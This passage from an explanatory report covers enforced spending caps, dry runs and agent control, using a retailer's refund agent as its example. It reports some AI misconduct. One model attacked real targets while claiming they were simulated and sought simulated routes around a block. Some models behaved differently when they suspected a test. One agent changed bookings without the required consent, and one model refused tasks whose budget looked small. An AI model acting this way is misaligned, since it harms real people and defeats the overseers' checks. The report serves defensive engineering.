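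In July, Anthropic considered this more an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had "arguably reasonably" believed what they were told. In its September assessment, it withdrew much of that defence. Anthropic had shown each tool result from the Mythos 5 incident to fresh copies of the same model, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on, and that the company had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

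The assessment also shows that a written statement about the mode can achieve little. Anthropic replayed the run with an added message limiting the model to the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. When a line stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model ended its original attempt to upload the package in every replay, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

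A model can also wrongly conclude that its targets are simulated when its internet access is intentional. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that real people would be harmed.

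The connection and the credentials therefore have to determine whether a run is dry or live. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended, regardless of the models' reasoning. UK AISI came to a similar view, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access among the changes the institute made before resuming its riskiest tests.

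At the retailer, the enforcement point should load credentials for a test payment account with no money in it unless the live flag is set, and the network should block the dry run from reaching the live service. Then a false statement in the prompt about whether the run is live cannot move any money. The heading on the preview should also come from the account in use. If it comes from the flag, a fault that connects a dry run to the live account will produce a page of real refunds headed "DRY RUN".

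Somebody also has to test the separation between the dry run and the live system, since two companies that specialise in this work had assumed it was there. Before each dry run, the retailer could use the agent's own connection to request a one-cent refund to a card the retailer owns, and if the cent arrives, the agent is connected to the live system.

### Does an agent that suspects a test behave normally?

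A dry run can be complete, current and properly isolated and still mislead if the agent behaves differently because it suspects that its actions have no real effects. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A good result in such a test therefore almost never comes from an unsuspecting model. The figure doesn't show that suspicion changed what the model did, or that the model would be as suspicious of an ordinary refund request.

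Figures for how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour are harder to find. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced alignment test results. Anthropic has a measure that is closer to behaviour than a count of suspicions, because it detects cases where a model's internal activity connects the idea of being tested to a choice the model makes. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached the measure's threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how large the effect is, or whether it makes the model look better or worse.

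*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. A false description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

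If the same holds for refunds, the agent's guess about the purpose of the dry run matters more than whether it notices that it is in one. An agent that thinks the retailer is testing its resistance to fraud might refuse genuine customers, and one that thinks the test is about customer service might pay people who are owed nothing. Either way, the supervisor would set the live flag based on the wrong error rate.

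The retailer can give the agent fewer clues that it is in a dry run by using real customers' requests and the same prompt and tools as in the live run. The most obvious clue is the enforcement point's reply, "dry run: nothing was done". A test payment account that replies in the usual format removes this clue and gives the later steps of a task consistent records to read.

The agent will probably still have some suspicion that it is being tested, so the retailer should discount good behaviour more than bad. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the refund agent proposes $240 for a customer who is owed $40, and remarks that no real money is involved, the supervisor should count it as a failure, because the agent might make the same remark and the same mistake with the live account. A month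 of correct proposals is weaker evidence, though nobody yet knows how much weaker.

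## How is a hard cap enforced so that the agent cannot exceed it?

A hard cap limits the damage from errors that the dry run misses, but only if the enforcement point checks each action against the cap before it runs, using a total that is correct at that moment.

### Kinds of cap

The retailer could add other kinds of cap to the three it has, and each kind needs different information:

| Kind of cap | What the enforcement point must know | For the refund agent |
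|---|---|---|
| Per action | the current request | $250 per refund |
| Count | the number of actions in the period | 40 refunds an hour |
| Value per period | the total paid in the period | $12,000 a day |
| Whole task | the total paid since the task began | a limit on everything paid out in one customer's case |
| Per recipient | the total paid to each recipient | a monthly limit for each customer |
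| Minimum balance | the money left in the account | a floor for the refund account |

Suppose a fraudster with ten orders collects ten refunds of $200 in one day. The $2,000 total is well within the daily cap, so only a per-recipient cap would stop this. A minimum balance applies to all withdrawals from the account, including those by people and other programs. In its simplest form, the retailer keeps only a day's worth of refunds in the account, and the payment service can't pay out more than the account holds.

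Circle, the company behind the dollar-backed cryptocurrency USDC, offers wallets for agents with several of these caps. A user who sets limits must set one each for a single transaction, a day, a week and a month, and none may be larger than the next. If the user sets one limit for all blockchains and another for a particular one, the stricter limit applies. The default limit is 100 USDC a month. Docker, whose software can also run agents, sets no limit for an agent without a declared budget.

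An agent must not be able to change its own cap. Circle confirms cap changes with a code sent by email, so it warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to their inbox.

### Fixed windows, rolling windows and token buckets

A cap of "$12,000 a day" can mean several things. The simplest is a fixed window, in which the enforcement point keeps a running total and resets it to zero at midnight. Suppose the refund agent goes wrong at 6 p.m. and starts paying 40 refunds an hour, averaging $50 each. It reaches $12,000 at midnight, the total resets, and by 6 a.m. the agent has paid out another $12,000. The retailer has lost $24,000 in twelve hours, even though the agent never exceeded the cap.

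With refunds of $250, this takes only about two hours. The agent pays eight refunds just before 11 p.m., 40 in the hour before midnight, 40 in the hour after, and eight just after 1 a.m. The hourly limit has the same weakness if it resets on the hour. The agent could pay 40 refunds at 11:59 and 40 more at midnight, spending $20,000 in about a minute. A monthly limit that resets with the billing cycle, like the one in OpenAI's *Spend limits*, can let the agent spend twice the limit around the end of a month.

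A rolling window avoids this. The enforcement point stores the time and amount of every refund and allows a new one only if it keeps the total for the last 24 hours within $12,000. No 24-hour period can then exceed the cap, whenever it starts. This requires a longer record, but at 200 refunds a day the extra storage is trivial.

A rolling window still allows the whole amount to go out at once. A token bucket also limits bursts. (These tokens are unrelated to the tokens that language models process.) The bucket holds an allowance of at most b dollars and refills at r dollars an hour. The enforcement point deducts each refund it allows from the bucket and refuses any refund larger than what is left.

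The agent can spend at most b + rT in any period of T hours, because the bucket holds at most b at the start and gains at most rT during the period.

With b = $1,200 and r = $450, the refund agent could pay out at most $1,650 in an hour and $12,000 in 24 hours. Under the rolling window and the hourly limit, it could pay out $10,000 in the first hour. But the bucket would also block more genuine refunds. It holds at most $1,200 even after a quiet morning, so a busy afternoon would soon empty it.

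A developer could easily set b to the full daily cap of $12,000 and r to $500 per hour, a twenty-fourth of the cap. The formula then gives $24,000 for the first 24 hours, which is twice the cap, as in the midnight problem.

Providers don't always enforce a limit over the period they state. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a limit of 60 requests per minute may be enforced as one request per second. An agent that sends ten requests at once may therefore have some refused, even though it is far below 60. This is safe for a cap meant to limit harm, because the limit is stricter than stated.

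### Checking and reserving in one step

Suppose the refund agent has paid out $11,800 in the last 24 hours, and two refunds of $150 arrive at the same moment. The enforcement point reads the total for the first refund, calculates that the new total would be $11,950, and approves it because that is within the cap. Before recording that refund, it reads the same $11,800 total for the second and approves that one too. Because of this timing error, which programmers call a race condition, both refunds go through and the total reaches $12,100, which is over the cap.

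The excess is small with two refunds, but it grows with the number of requests in progress. If the enforcement point updates its total only after the payment service replies, ten $250 refunds still awaiting replies could put the agent almost $2,500 over the cap.

The solution is to check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step:

```
lock the counter                     # other requests must wait
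    allowed = (total + amount <= cap)
    if allowed: total = total + amount
unlock the counter

if not allowed: refuse
otherwise: send the payment
if the payment certainly failed: subtract amount from total
```

The second refund now has to wait until the first has raised the total to $11,950. The enforcement point then refuses the second refund because it would bring the total to $12,100, which is above the cap.

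Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes a protocol for agents that pay with cryptocurrency, in which software holding the signing keys checks every payment in a fixed order:

1. The amount is within the limit for one transaction.
2. The time is within the permitted hours.
3. The recipient is on the approved list.
4. The blockchain is on the approved list.
5. The type of operation is on the approved list.
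6. The agent has made a successful payment under this policy before, if the principal wants to review the first one.
7. The payment leaves the minimum balance in the account.
8. The amount fits into the remaining budgets, counting money that other requests have reserved.

The software performs the eighth check, on the budget, and reserves the money in a single step, during which it handles no other request. This check probably belongs at the end because it is the only one that changes anything. If it came first, a payment to a forbidden recipient would tie up part of the budget until the software released it. The minimum balance may be less safe, because Wang describes only the budget check as joined to a reservation. Two simultaneous payments might each appear to leave enough in the account but together take it below the minimum.

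The software releases a reservation only if it fails to sign the payment. Once it has issued a signed payment, the money stays reserved even if nothing seems to happen, because the agent could still send the payment later. The retailer needs the same rule for a refund request that gets no reply. The payment service may have paid the refund, so the $150 has to stay in the total until someone confirms that it didn't.

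An agent under AESP can have several policies, and a payment needs to satisfy only one of them, so the loosest policy that fits sets the limit. In Circle's wallets, the strictest one does. AESP's rule lets a principal add a special allowance for one supplier without rewriting everything else, but one careless policy can allow payments that the others would block. If no policy allows a payment, a person decides, so the caps are hard for the agent but not for its principal. Wang has published working software, but presents claims about its effectiveness as hypotheses for future tests.

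The running total also has to survive a crash. If it exists only in memory, restarting the enforcement point sets it to zero and gives the agent another $12,000. A lock inside one program can't enforce the cap if the retailer runs two copies of the enforcement point for speed and each keeps its own total. Both copies need to use one shared record, and a copy that can't reach it should refuse the agent's requests.

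### Overruns in real agent software

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases in which agents spent more on model calls than their users intended, drawn from public GitHub bug reports for 21 software projects. Each project had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and either an option for limiting cost or a report of runaway spending. Khan searched the reports for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Of those 110, the 47 that were not confirmed cases of overspending mostly concerned missing features that developers acknowledged or users requested. The largest loss was about $2,150, reported by a single user.

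A second person classified the reports independently and largely agreed with the first about what counted as an incident (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed much less about the causes (0.44), so the numbers for each cause are rough. The sample can't show how common overruns are, as Khan acknowledges, because it consists of projects and reports chosen for having the problem. It also leaves out closed products and reports in other languages. Khan found no case where something prevented the overrun before a user had paid, but such cases were unlikely to appear in a collection of complaints. A second search started from 20 popular projects without the filter for cost problems and found possible cases in 12 of them, but only one person classified those.

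Eleven of the 110 entries involve an agent that hands work to several sub-agents at once. Khan reproduced this with three sub-agents that each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. A call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, so all three together cost 69. Khan ran each version 30 times:

| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Budget | Runs over budget | Sub-agents that ran | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
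| One counter, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| One counter, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 23 |
| A separate third for each | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| A separate third for each | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 | 69 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents checked the budget before any of them had recorded its spending. Khan set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so the 30 runs are closer to one observation than to 30. They show that the fault occurs reliably under these conditions, but not how often it occurs elsewhere. The same code stayed within budget whenever the budget covered all three calls, so a developer who tested only with budgets that large would never see the fault.

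Khan's solution uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler can ensure that a program uses a value only once. A program that lets two sub-agents spend the same budget doesn't compile, so programmers don't have to remember to use a lock. For a single agent, a four-line counter in Python worked equally well.

Khan also tested five existing ways of limiting an agent that keeps retrying, and with each of them the agent exceeded a two-cent budget in every run. Some limited the number of calls, which doesn't limit the cost if the calls are long. In a related test with a smaller budget, such limits allowed up to 14 times the intended spending. The others tracked the cost but checked it only after each call, when the agent had already spent the money.

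To stay within budget, the software has to reserve the most that a call could cost, then release whatever the call didn't spend. That maximum is hard to estimate for model calls. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, and in one trial with a five-cent budget it refused 18 of 40 tasks and left almost a fifth of the money unspent. Even that estimate may be too low for models that bill for hidden reasoning. The retailer's cap is easier to enforce because the amount of a refund is known before the enforcement point sends it.

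Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a spending cap for agents on the company's servers that allows a small excess instead. The platform checks the cost between calls and lets a call in progress finish, so a session with a 50-cent budget can stop at 53 cents. The excess is at most one call for each thread, or parallel line of work. This is a sensible compromise for model calls costing a few cents, but the retailer has less reason to accept it for refunds of up to $250.

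### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Khan's results show a trade-off between sharing a budget and dividing it. With a budget of 60, a shared counter let one sub-agent do its work. Dividing the budget in three let none of them start, because each share of 20 was less than the 31 that a sub-agent had to reserve. But a divided budget stops one faulty sub-agent from using up the others' shares. Anthropic shares one budget among all the threads in a session, but an agent that starts many sessions gets the full budget for each one, so its total spending has no limit.

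In *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a software library that enforces rules on agents, an agent that delegates work to a sub-agent also gives it part of its budget, and the library subtracts that part from what the agent has left. If the parent agent has a limit on something, the sub-agent must have one too. AESP has a similar rule, and also counts a sub-agent's spending against its parent's budget.

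The code that tracks the budget has to reject invalid amounts. Version 0.0.3 of Concordat accepted negative ones. If an agent with $500 gave a sub-agent −$100, the library subtracted −$100 from $500 and left the agent with $600. That version also let an agent continue after it had used up its dollar budget. Sikaroudi fixed both errors in the next version.

The retailer's enforcement point could have the same weakness. A "refund" of −$200 passes the per-action cap, since −200 is less than 250, and lowers the day's total by $200. If the payment service rejects the negative amount after the enforcement point has adjusted its total, the agent has gained $200 of allowance. The special value NaN ("not a number") can be worse. Adding it to the day's total makes the total NaN, and in most programming languages, testing whether NaN is above the cap returns false. That refund therefore passes the daily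 cap, as does every later one, because the total stays NaN. The enforcement point should refuse any amount that isn't an ordinary positive number before checking the caps.

### Units

A cap also fails if it is in a different unit from the amounts checked against it. Suppose the enforcement point stores the $250 cap as 25,000 cents, but the refund agent sends its amounts in dollars. A refund of $310 arrives as 310 and passes, as would one of $20,000. Nobody would notice until the agent made a large mistake. The reverse error is much safer. If the cap is stored as 250 and the amounts arrive in cents, the enforcement point refuses every refund above $2.50, and customers complain within the hour.

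Anthropic's session budgets accept only whole cents written as text, so "125" means $1.25. A user who enters "25.00" gets an error, and one who enters "125" to mean $125 gets an agent that stops almost at once. Khan's library counts in "micro-cents", which Khan defines as $0.00001, a thousandth of a cent, not a millionth. A developer who trusted the name and wanted a limit of $1 would enter 100,000,000 and get a limit of $1,000.

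AESP sets a separate limit for each currency and never converts between them. It doesn't approve payments in a currency that has no limit, so an agent can't get around a dollar cap by switching to an uncapped currency. But no single cap covers total spending across currencies.

### Retries

Software often repeats a request when a network failure leaves it without a reply. If the payment service had already paid the first $40, the repeated request brings the customer's total to $80. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a program repeats a request. If the payment service has already received a request with that label, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again.

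*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental payment system for agents that uses such keys. If an agent repeats a payment with the same key, the system returns the original receipt. If the key is new but the agent has already paid the bill, the system rejects the payment. This second rule matters with agents because a model that retries a payment may produce a new request with a new key.

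The enforcement point should therefore create the key itself from something that doesn't change between attempts, such as the customer's return number. An order number alone isn't specific enough, since a customer may return two items from the same order on different days. A key based on the return number would also have stopped the agent from paying the "pending" $90 refund twice.

A retried request should count only once towards the caps. If the enforcement point counts it twice, the agent runs out of allowance too early, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. If it releases the first reservation when the request times out, and the payment then goes through, the recorded total for the day is too low and the agent can exceed the cap.

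Uddin and colleagues also check a daily budget, and they use database transactions to stop two requests from changing the same payment record at once. But in the steps they list, the budget check comes before the transaction and counts only completed payments, so two simultaneous payments could perhaps both pass it. This would be the same race that Khan reproduced.

### Alerts and hints that look like limits

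Some settings that look like caps don't block any requests. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer with dozens of projects had assumed their budgets were hard limits until they tested one set to $1. When spending passed $1, the customer received a warning email, but requests continued to work. Another thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes an explanation that the monthly budget was a "soft" threshold for alerts, not a hard cap.

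OpenAI rejects requests at the spending limit only if the customer has turned on "Enforce a hard limit". Even then, spending can slightly exceed the limit because enforcement isn't instantaneous. Anthropic's session budget is an enforced cap, and *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) recommends it for agents that run unattended. Anthropic also has a similarly named task budget, which its *Task budgets* calls "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The task budget shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens so that it can pace its work, but the model may go over. If the budget is clearly too small for the task, the model may refuse to start.

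A principal can find out which kind of limit it has by setting the limit to a dollar and trying to exceed it, as the forum user did. With Circle's wallets, this test requires real money because the limits don't work on test networks.

A cap written in the prompt is weaker still, because it may not reach the model. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software shortens or summarises the earlier parts of a long task. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) replayed records of real agent tasks under increasing pressure for space. Rules in the protected part of the prompt were always kept. When the rule was in the ordinary task history, some software dropped it, some weakened it in a summary, and some kept it only by exceeding the available space. Anthropic's countdown has a similar gap, because it restarts from the full budget when a developer's software summarises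 the history, unless the developer passes on the remaining amount.

Losing the rule doesn't necessarily lead to harm. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro found no unsafe proposals in 90 trials. Sikaroudi provides clearer evidence that rules in a prompt can fail even when the model can read them. The test used an airline's customer-service agent whose instructions required an explicit "yes" before it changed a booking. Simulated customers answered its first request with "just do it and stop asking". The ordinary agent made changes without a yes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with the older GPT-4.1. It made none under Concordat, a library that withholds the tools for making changes until the customer says yes. The library and the test used the same definition of a yes, which guaranteed that zero, so the ordinary agent's failure rate is the more important result.

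### Knight Capital: a limit outside the path of the orders

The most expensive example of an unenforced limit comes from automated trading, years before AI agents. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, describes a failure at Knight, a large broker, on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed the eighth, which still contained a disused function called Power Peg. The new software reused an old setting that switched this function on.

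Power Peg split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once they added up to the full amount. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept the count, and had not retested Power Peg. As a result, the server kept sending orders, producing more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million position limit on the internal account where the unexplained trades collected. By the time Knight stopped the server, it had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. The limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders. It depended on staff watching a screen that showed positions after the trades had happened. The screen didn't display the limits, sent no alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell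 where it came from.

Other safeguards had similar gaps. Knight checked customers' orders before they reached the router, but had too few checks on the orders the router sent out. A limit on the price of each order didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including these 212. Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the Power Peg error before the opening, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings, according to an SEC press release (2013).

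If the router had refused any order that would take the account above $2 million, the same faulty code would probably have caused only a minor loss. The retailer would have the same weakness if its $12,000 cap only appeared on a dashboard while the agent sent refunds directly to the payment service.

A cap can also cover the main way an agent spends money but miss another. On a blockchain, a wallet's owner can approve someone else to withdraw money later. Circle counts the full amount of such an approval towards the limits when the agent requests it. But someone who already has an approval can withdraw the money without going through Circle, so the limits have no effect. The retailer should check what else its agent can give away, such as store credit or discount codes, and whether those requests pass through the enforcement point.

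### What to tell the agent when an action is refused

The agent's next step depends on the reply it gets. If the enforcement point returns only "error", the agent may try again and again, as the accounting agent did when its tool failed. A useful reply names the limit, and states whether waiting will help and what to do instead:

```
REFUSED: refund of $310.00 on order 90417
Limit:   $250 per refund
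Retry:   no, and do not divide it into smaller refunds
Next:    pass the case to a supervisor and tell the customer
```

Without the third line, a helpful agent might well pay $250 and then $60. The agent may still ignore that instruction, so the reply can't replace other limits.

Docker's software stops a run with a message that names the limit reached. When a customer reaches a spending limit they set, Anthropic states which limit it was and when access resumes. OpenAI's reply includes a specific code for a spending limit, but uses the general error number 429, which also covers sending requests too quickly. A program that waits a few seconds and retries after every 429 could keep retrying until the next month.

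Sikaroudi found that when enforcement kept a task from being completed, it was mostly because of what the agent did after a refusal. In 13 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, only the ordinary agent completed the task. In 11 of those, the agent under Concordat gave up and transferred the customer to a person. Sikaroudi then added three sentences to its instructions, telling it that a customer's impatience was neither a yes nor a reason to transfer, and that it should explain the rule and ask again. In the next test, it transferred 7 customers, compared with 11 for the ordinary agent. That test used a different model, though, so the new instructions may not be the reason.

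Ideally, agents would see a limit coming and finish in good order, but they are poor at this. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five models doing four kinds of task, including fixing software and managing a warehouse, then replayed each run and asked the model at every step how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still mostly expected to succeed after using 60% of the budget, and recognised the failure only in the last fifth.

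The models' warnings were still useful. Stopping a run when the model labeled the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, and newer ones may do better. But Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between how well a model did a task and how well it predicted the cost, so better agents may not plan better for a cap.

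The retailer doesn't have to rely on the agent to plan ahead. Before the agent starts a case, the enforcement point can check whether at least $250 of the daily allowance is left, and reserve that amount until the case is closed. If there isn't enough, the case waits, so the agent never promises a customer money it can't pay.

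## How are the numbers chosen?

A principal can start from the largest loss it could bear, which gives the highest safe cap, or from what the agent needs to do its legitimate work, which gives the lowest practical cap. If the highest safe cap is above the lowest practical one, the principal can pick any number between them. If it is below, no cap will work, and something else about the agent has to change.

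### From above: the loss the principal can bear

The retailer decides how much it could lose to one fault without serious trouble, then sets its limits so that exposure stays below that amount:

```
exposure = min(cumulative cap, burst + rate × time to detect and stop)
           − amount recovered
```

The rate is the most the limits allow the agent to pay per hour, even if it normally pays less. The burst is the amount it can pay at once on top of that rate.

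Suppose the refund agent goes wrong and the retailer needs three hours to notice and stop it. With a cap of $250 per refund and a rolling limit of 40 refunds an hour, the agent could pay out $10,000 an hour, or $30,000 in total. If the hourly limit instead reset on the hour, the agent could pay out another $10,000. A rolling daily cap reduces the total to $12,000. The retailer treats all money wrongly paid out as lost, so its exposure is $12,000.

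The usual loss would be much smaller, because legitimate refunds from the previous 24 hours take up most of the rolling cap. If they come to $10,000, the faulty agent has $2,000 left, plus about $420 an hour as old refunds drop out of the window. Over three hours it could pay out about $3,250. It could pay out the full $12,000 only after a day without refunds, for example when it has just gone live. But the formula assumes that someone notices the fault within a day. A fault that ran for a week could cost up to $84,000 under the same cap.

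For fast systems, the time to detect a fault matters more than anything else in the formula. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes it would enter orders worth $720 million.

A limit that reacts to losses, instead of refusing actions beforehand, has the same delay. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents whose owner could tolerate a loss of $250,000. An automatic stop triggered when observed losses reached that amount. The actual loss was 1.03 times the tolerance when losses were reported instantly, and 2.2 times when the reports arrived 50 time steps late.

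The amount recovered is the easiest part of the formula to get wrong. In Mohammadi's simulation, the owner recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average. The software counts 52% of each purchase against the budget, rather than the average loss of 25%, because it uses a pessimistic estimate that the true loss exceeds only one time in 20. Even that estimate was too low when the event that set off a wave of purchases also cut the average recovery to 25%. Losses then exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although the software's own total stayed within budget. The retailer could underestimate its losses in the same way, because many customers might return a mistaken refund, but a group of fraudsters who caused the mistakes would not.

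Overestimating losses is safer than underestimating them. When Mohammadi halved the amount counted for each purchase, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance without warning. Counting four times the correct amount let the agents carry out only 5% of what they proposed, but an owner would notice that and fix it within a day.

An action's price may also be a poor guide to the loss it can cause. A trading agent that sells a call option, which is a promise to deliver shares at a fixed price, collects a small fee. If it doesn't own the shares, its potential loss has no limit, because the share price can keep rising. According to *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), only 4 of 22 agent systems that can place options orders calculate and enforce a maximum loss beforehand. A cap for such an agent has to count the worst-case loss of the whole order, whereas for a refund that loss is just the amount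 refunded.

### From below: what honest work needs

The retailer can also use its records of honest refunds to count how many would exceed each cap. A cap of $250 per refund would send about one honest refund a day to a supervisor. A cap of $150 would send ten a day, but it would lower the maximum the agent could pay out in an hour from $10,000 to $6,000. A retailer with a supervisor on duty could reasonably choose either.

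The daily cap takes more calculation. Honest demand averages $10,000 a day, with a standard deviation of about $1,000, if the count includes the few large refunds that a supervisor approves. The chance that it exceeds $12,000 in any one 24-hour period is a little under 3%. But a rolling cap applies at every moment of the day, so it has many more chances to refuse something:

| Rolling daily cap | Days on which it refuses an honest refund | Most the agent can pay out in 24 hours |
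|---|---|---|
| $11,000 | about half | $11,000 |
| $12,000 | about 1 in 7 | $12,000 |
| $13,000 | about 1 in 50 | $13,000 |

Raising the cap from $12,000 to $13,000 would spare customers a delay on about 45 days a year. It would cost an extra $1,000 each time a fault reached the cap. If the retailer expects that once every two years, the average cost is $500 a year, which seems a good bargain. The retailer should still keep the lower cap if a $13,000 loss would put it in serious trouble.

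These figures assume that customers ask for refunds independently of one another. That assumption fails after a product recall, and the cap then blocks refunds when customers most want them. In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget equal to the owner's tolerance let through all the routine purchases before a sudden wave of demand, but only 14% of the wave. Once the agents had used up the budget, ordinary purchases also had to wait until it refilled. Doubling the budget let more of the wave through, but losses then exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs.

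A principal with several limits should decide how many wrongful refusals it can tolerate from all of them together. Srivastava and Paul (2026) built *Agentic Commerce Bench*, a test of fraud against agents that buy online services, from simulated purchases based on real payment data. They used only honest purchases to set their thresholds, so that the checks together would flag about 10% of those purchases for review. When they instead let each of seven checks flag 10% on its own, the checks together flagged 47% of honest purchases.

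In their results, the checks caught 26% of attacks when they could flag 1% of honest purchases, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. Going from 5% to 10% would therefore have doubled the share of honest purchases flagged without catching more attacks.

Some harmful actions look too much like honest ones for any threshold to separate them. In the benchmark, dishonest sellers charged 15% to 70% above their quoted price, but about one in seven honest purchases also cost more than 15% above the quote. The checks caught only 3% of the overcharging, and Srivastava and Paul estimate that catching more would mean refusing roughly a fifth of honest purchases. Similarly, no cap on the size of the refund agent's refunds can distinguish a mistaken $40 refund from a correct one.

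### When the two methods conflict

Suppose the retailer could bear a loss of only $5,000. A daily cap of $5,000 would block about half of the money owed to honest customers, so the retailer would have to change something other than the cap.

It could detect faults faster. Stopping the agent within half an hour wouldn't be enough by itself, because the hourly limit lets all 40 refunds, worth up to $10,000, go out in the first minute. If the enforcement point allowed only ten refunds in any 15 minutes, a fault that lasted half an hour could cost at most $5,000. Stopping the agent that quickly requires someone on watch at all hours, or an automatic stop. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) recommends an automatic stop for trading agents, and reports a few false halts per calm hour, depending on the threshold.

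The stop should only halt the agent, not also sell its holdings. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulated a market with a rule that sold an agent's holdings after a 3% loss. The rule turned 400 of 450 price shocks into a fall of more than half, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own loss thresholds.

The retailer could also make refunds reversible by holding each one for a day before sending it to the card. A supervisor who found a fault within that day could cancel the refunds still waiting, and the retailer would lose nothing on them. Customers would wait a day longer, though many already expect a card refund to take several days.

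The retailer could instead narrow the agent's task. If the agent handled only refunds of up to $50, it would still process 126 of the 200 a day, totaling only about $2,600. A daily cap of $3,500 would then block a legitimate refund on about one day in 50 and keep exposure well below $5,000. Employees would have to handle the other 74 refunds. This is probably the best choice for a retailer that already has the staff, since it requires no new software and nobody on watch at night.

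*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* recommends a similar adjustment for single actions. It sets a lower ceiling for an agent that acts on its own than for one that drafts actions for a person to approve, and an even lower ceiling if the action is hard to undo.

### Limits based on an agent's own history

A company with many agents may not want to study each one's work separately, and could instead set each agent's limit as a multiple of its typical payment. Srivastava and Paul do this for simulated agents, with limits between 2.5 and 12 times the typical payment, so a five-cent payment can be over the limit for one agent and ordinary for another. Their checks used thresholds fitted to each agent's own spending and caught 90% of payments that broke the limit and 89% of attacks in which payments steadily increased.

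A new agent has no history, so its first limit must be based on something else. Srivastava and Paul also point out that a patient attacker can change an agent's history. Their simulated attackers didn't adapt to the limits, so the 89% may be too optimistic.

Suppose the retailer replaces its fixed $12,000 cap with one set at 1.2 times the average daily total over the last 30 days. Honest claims stay at $10,000 a day, so the cap starts at $12,000. Fraudsters then claim just enough each day to bring the total up to the cap. Their claims raise the average, which raises the cap, which lets them claim more the next day. The cap reaches about $16,500 after a month and about $23,500 after two. By then the fraudsters have taken about $400,000 without ever exceeding the limit. Under the fixed cap they would have taken $2,000 a day, or $120,000 in total.

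A fixed ceiling above the moving limit stops this growth. The retailer can also compare refunds with something claimants can't easily change, such as the number of returned parcels that reach its warehouse. Srivastava and Paul suggest a similar check against overcharging, using the price a seller advertises to everyone. The seller would have to raise its price for every buyer to shift that reference.

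### Warnings and throttling below the cap

A soft threshold is a level below the hard cap at which the enforcement point warns someone or slows the agent down but doesn't yet refuse. The SEC suggested that brokers use such warnings so they can act before a customer reaches a limit.

For the refund agent, a warning based on hourly payouts works better than the common choice of 80% of the cap. That 80% is $9,600, which is less than the agent pays out on an average day, so the warning would go off on most days. If the agent pays 20 legitimate refunds in a busy hour, they come to about $1,000. A warning at $2,500 in any hour would therefore rarely be a false alarm, and an agent that had started paying $250 every time would trigger it with its tenth refund of the hour.

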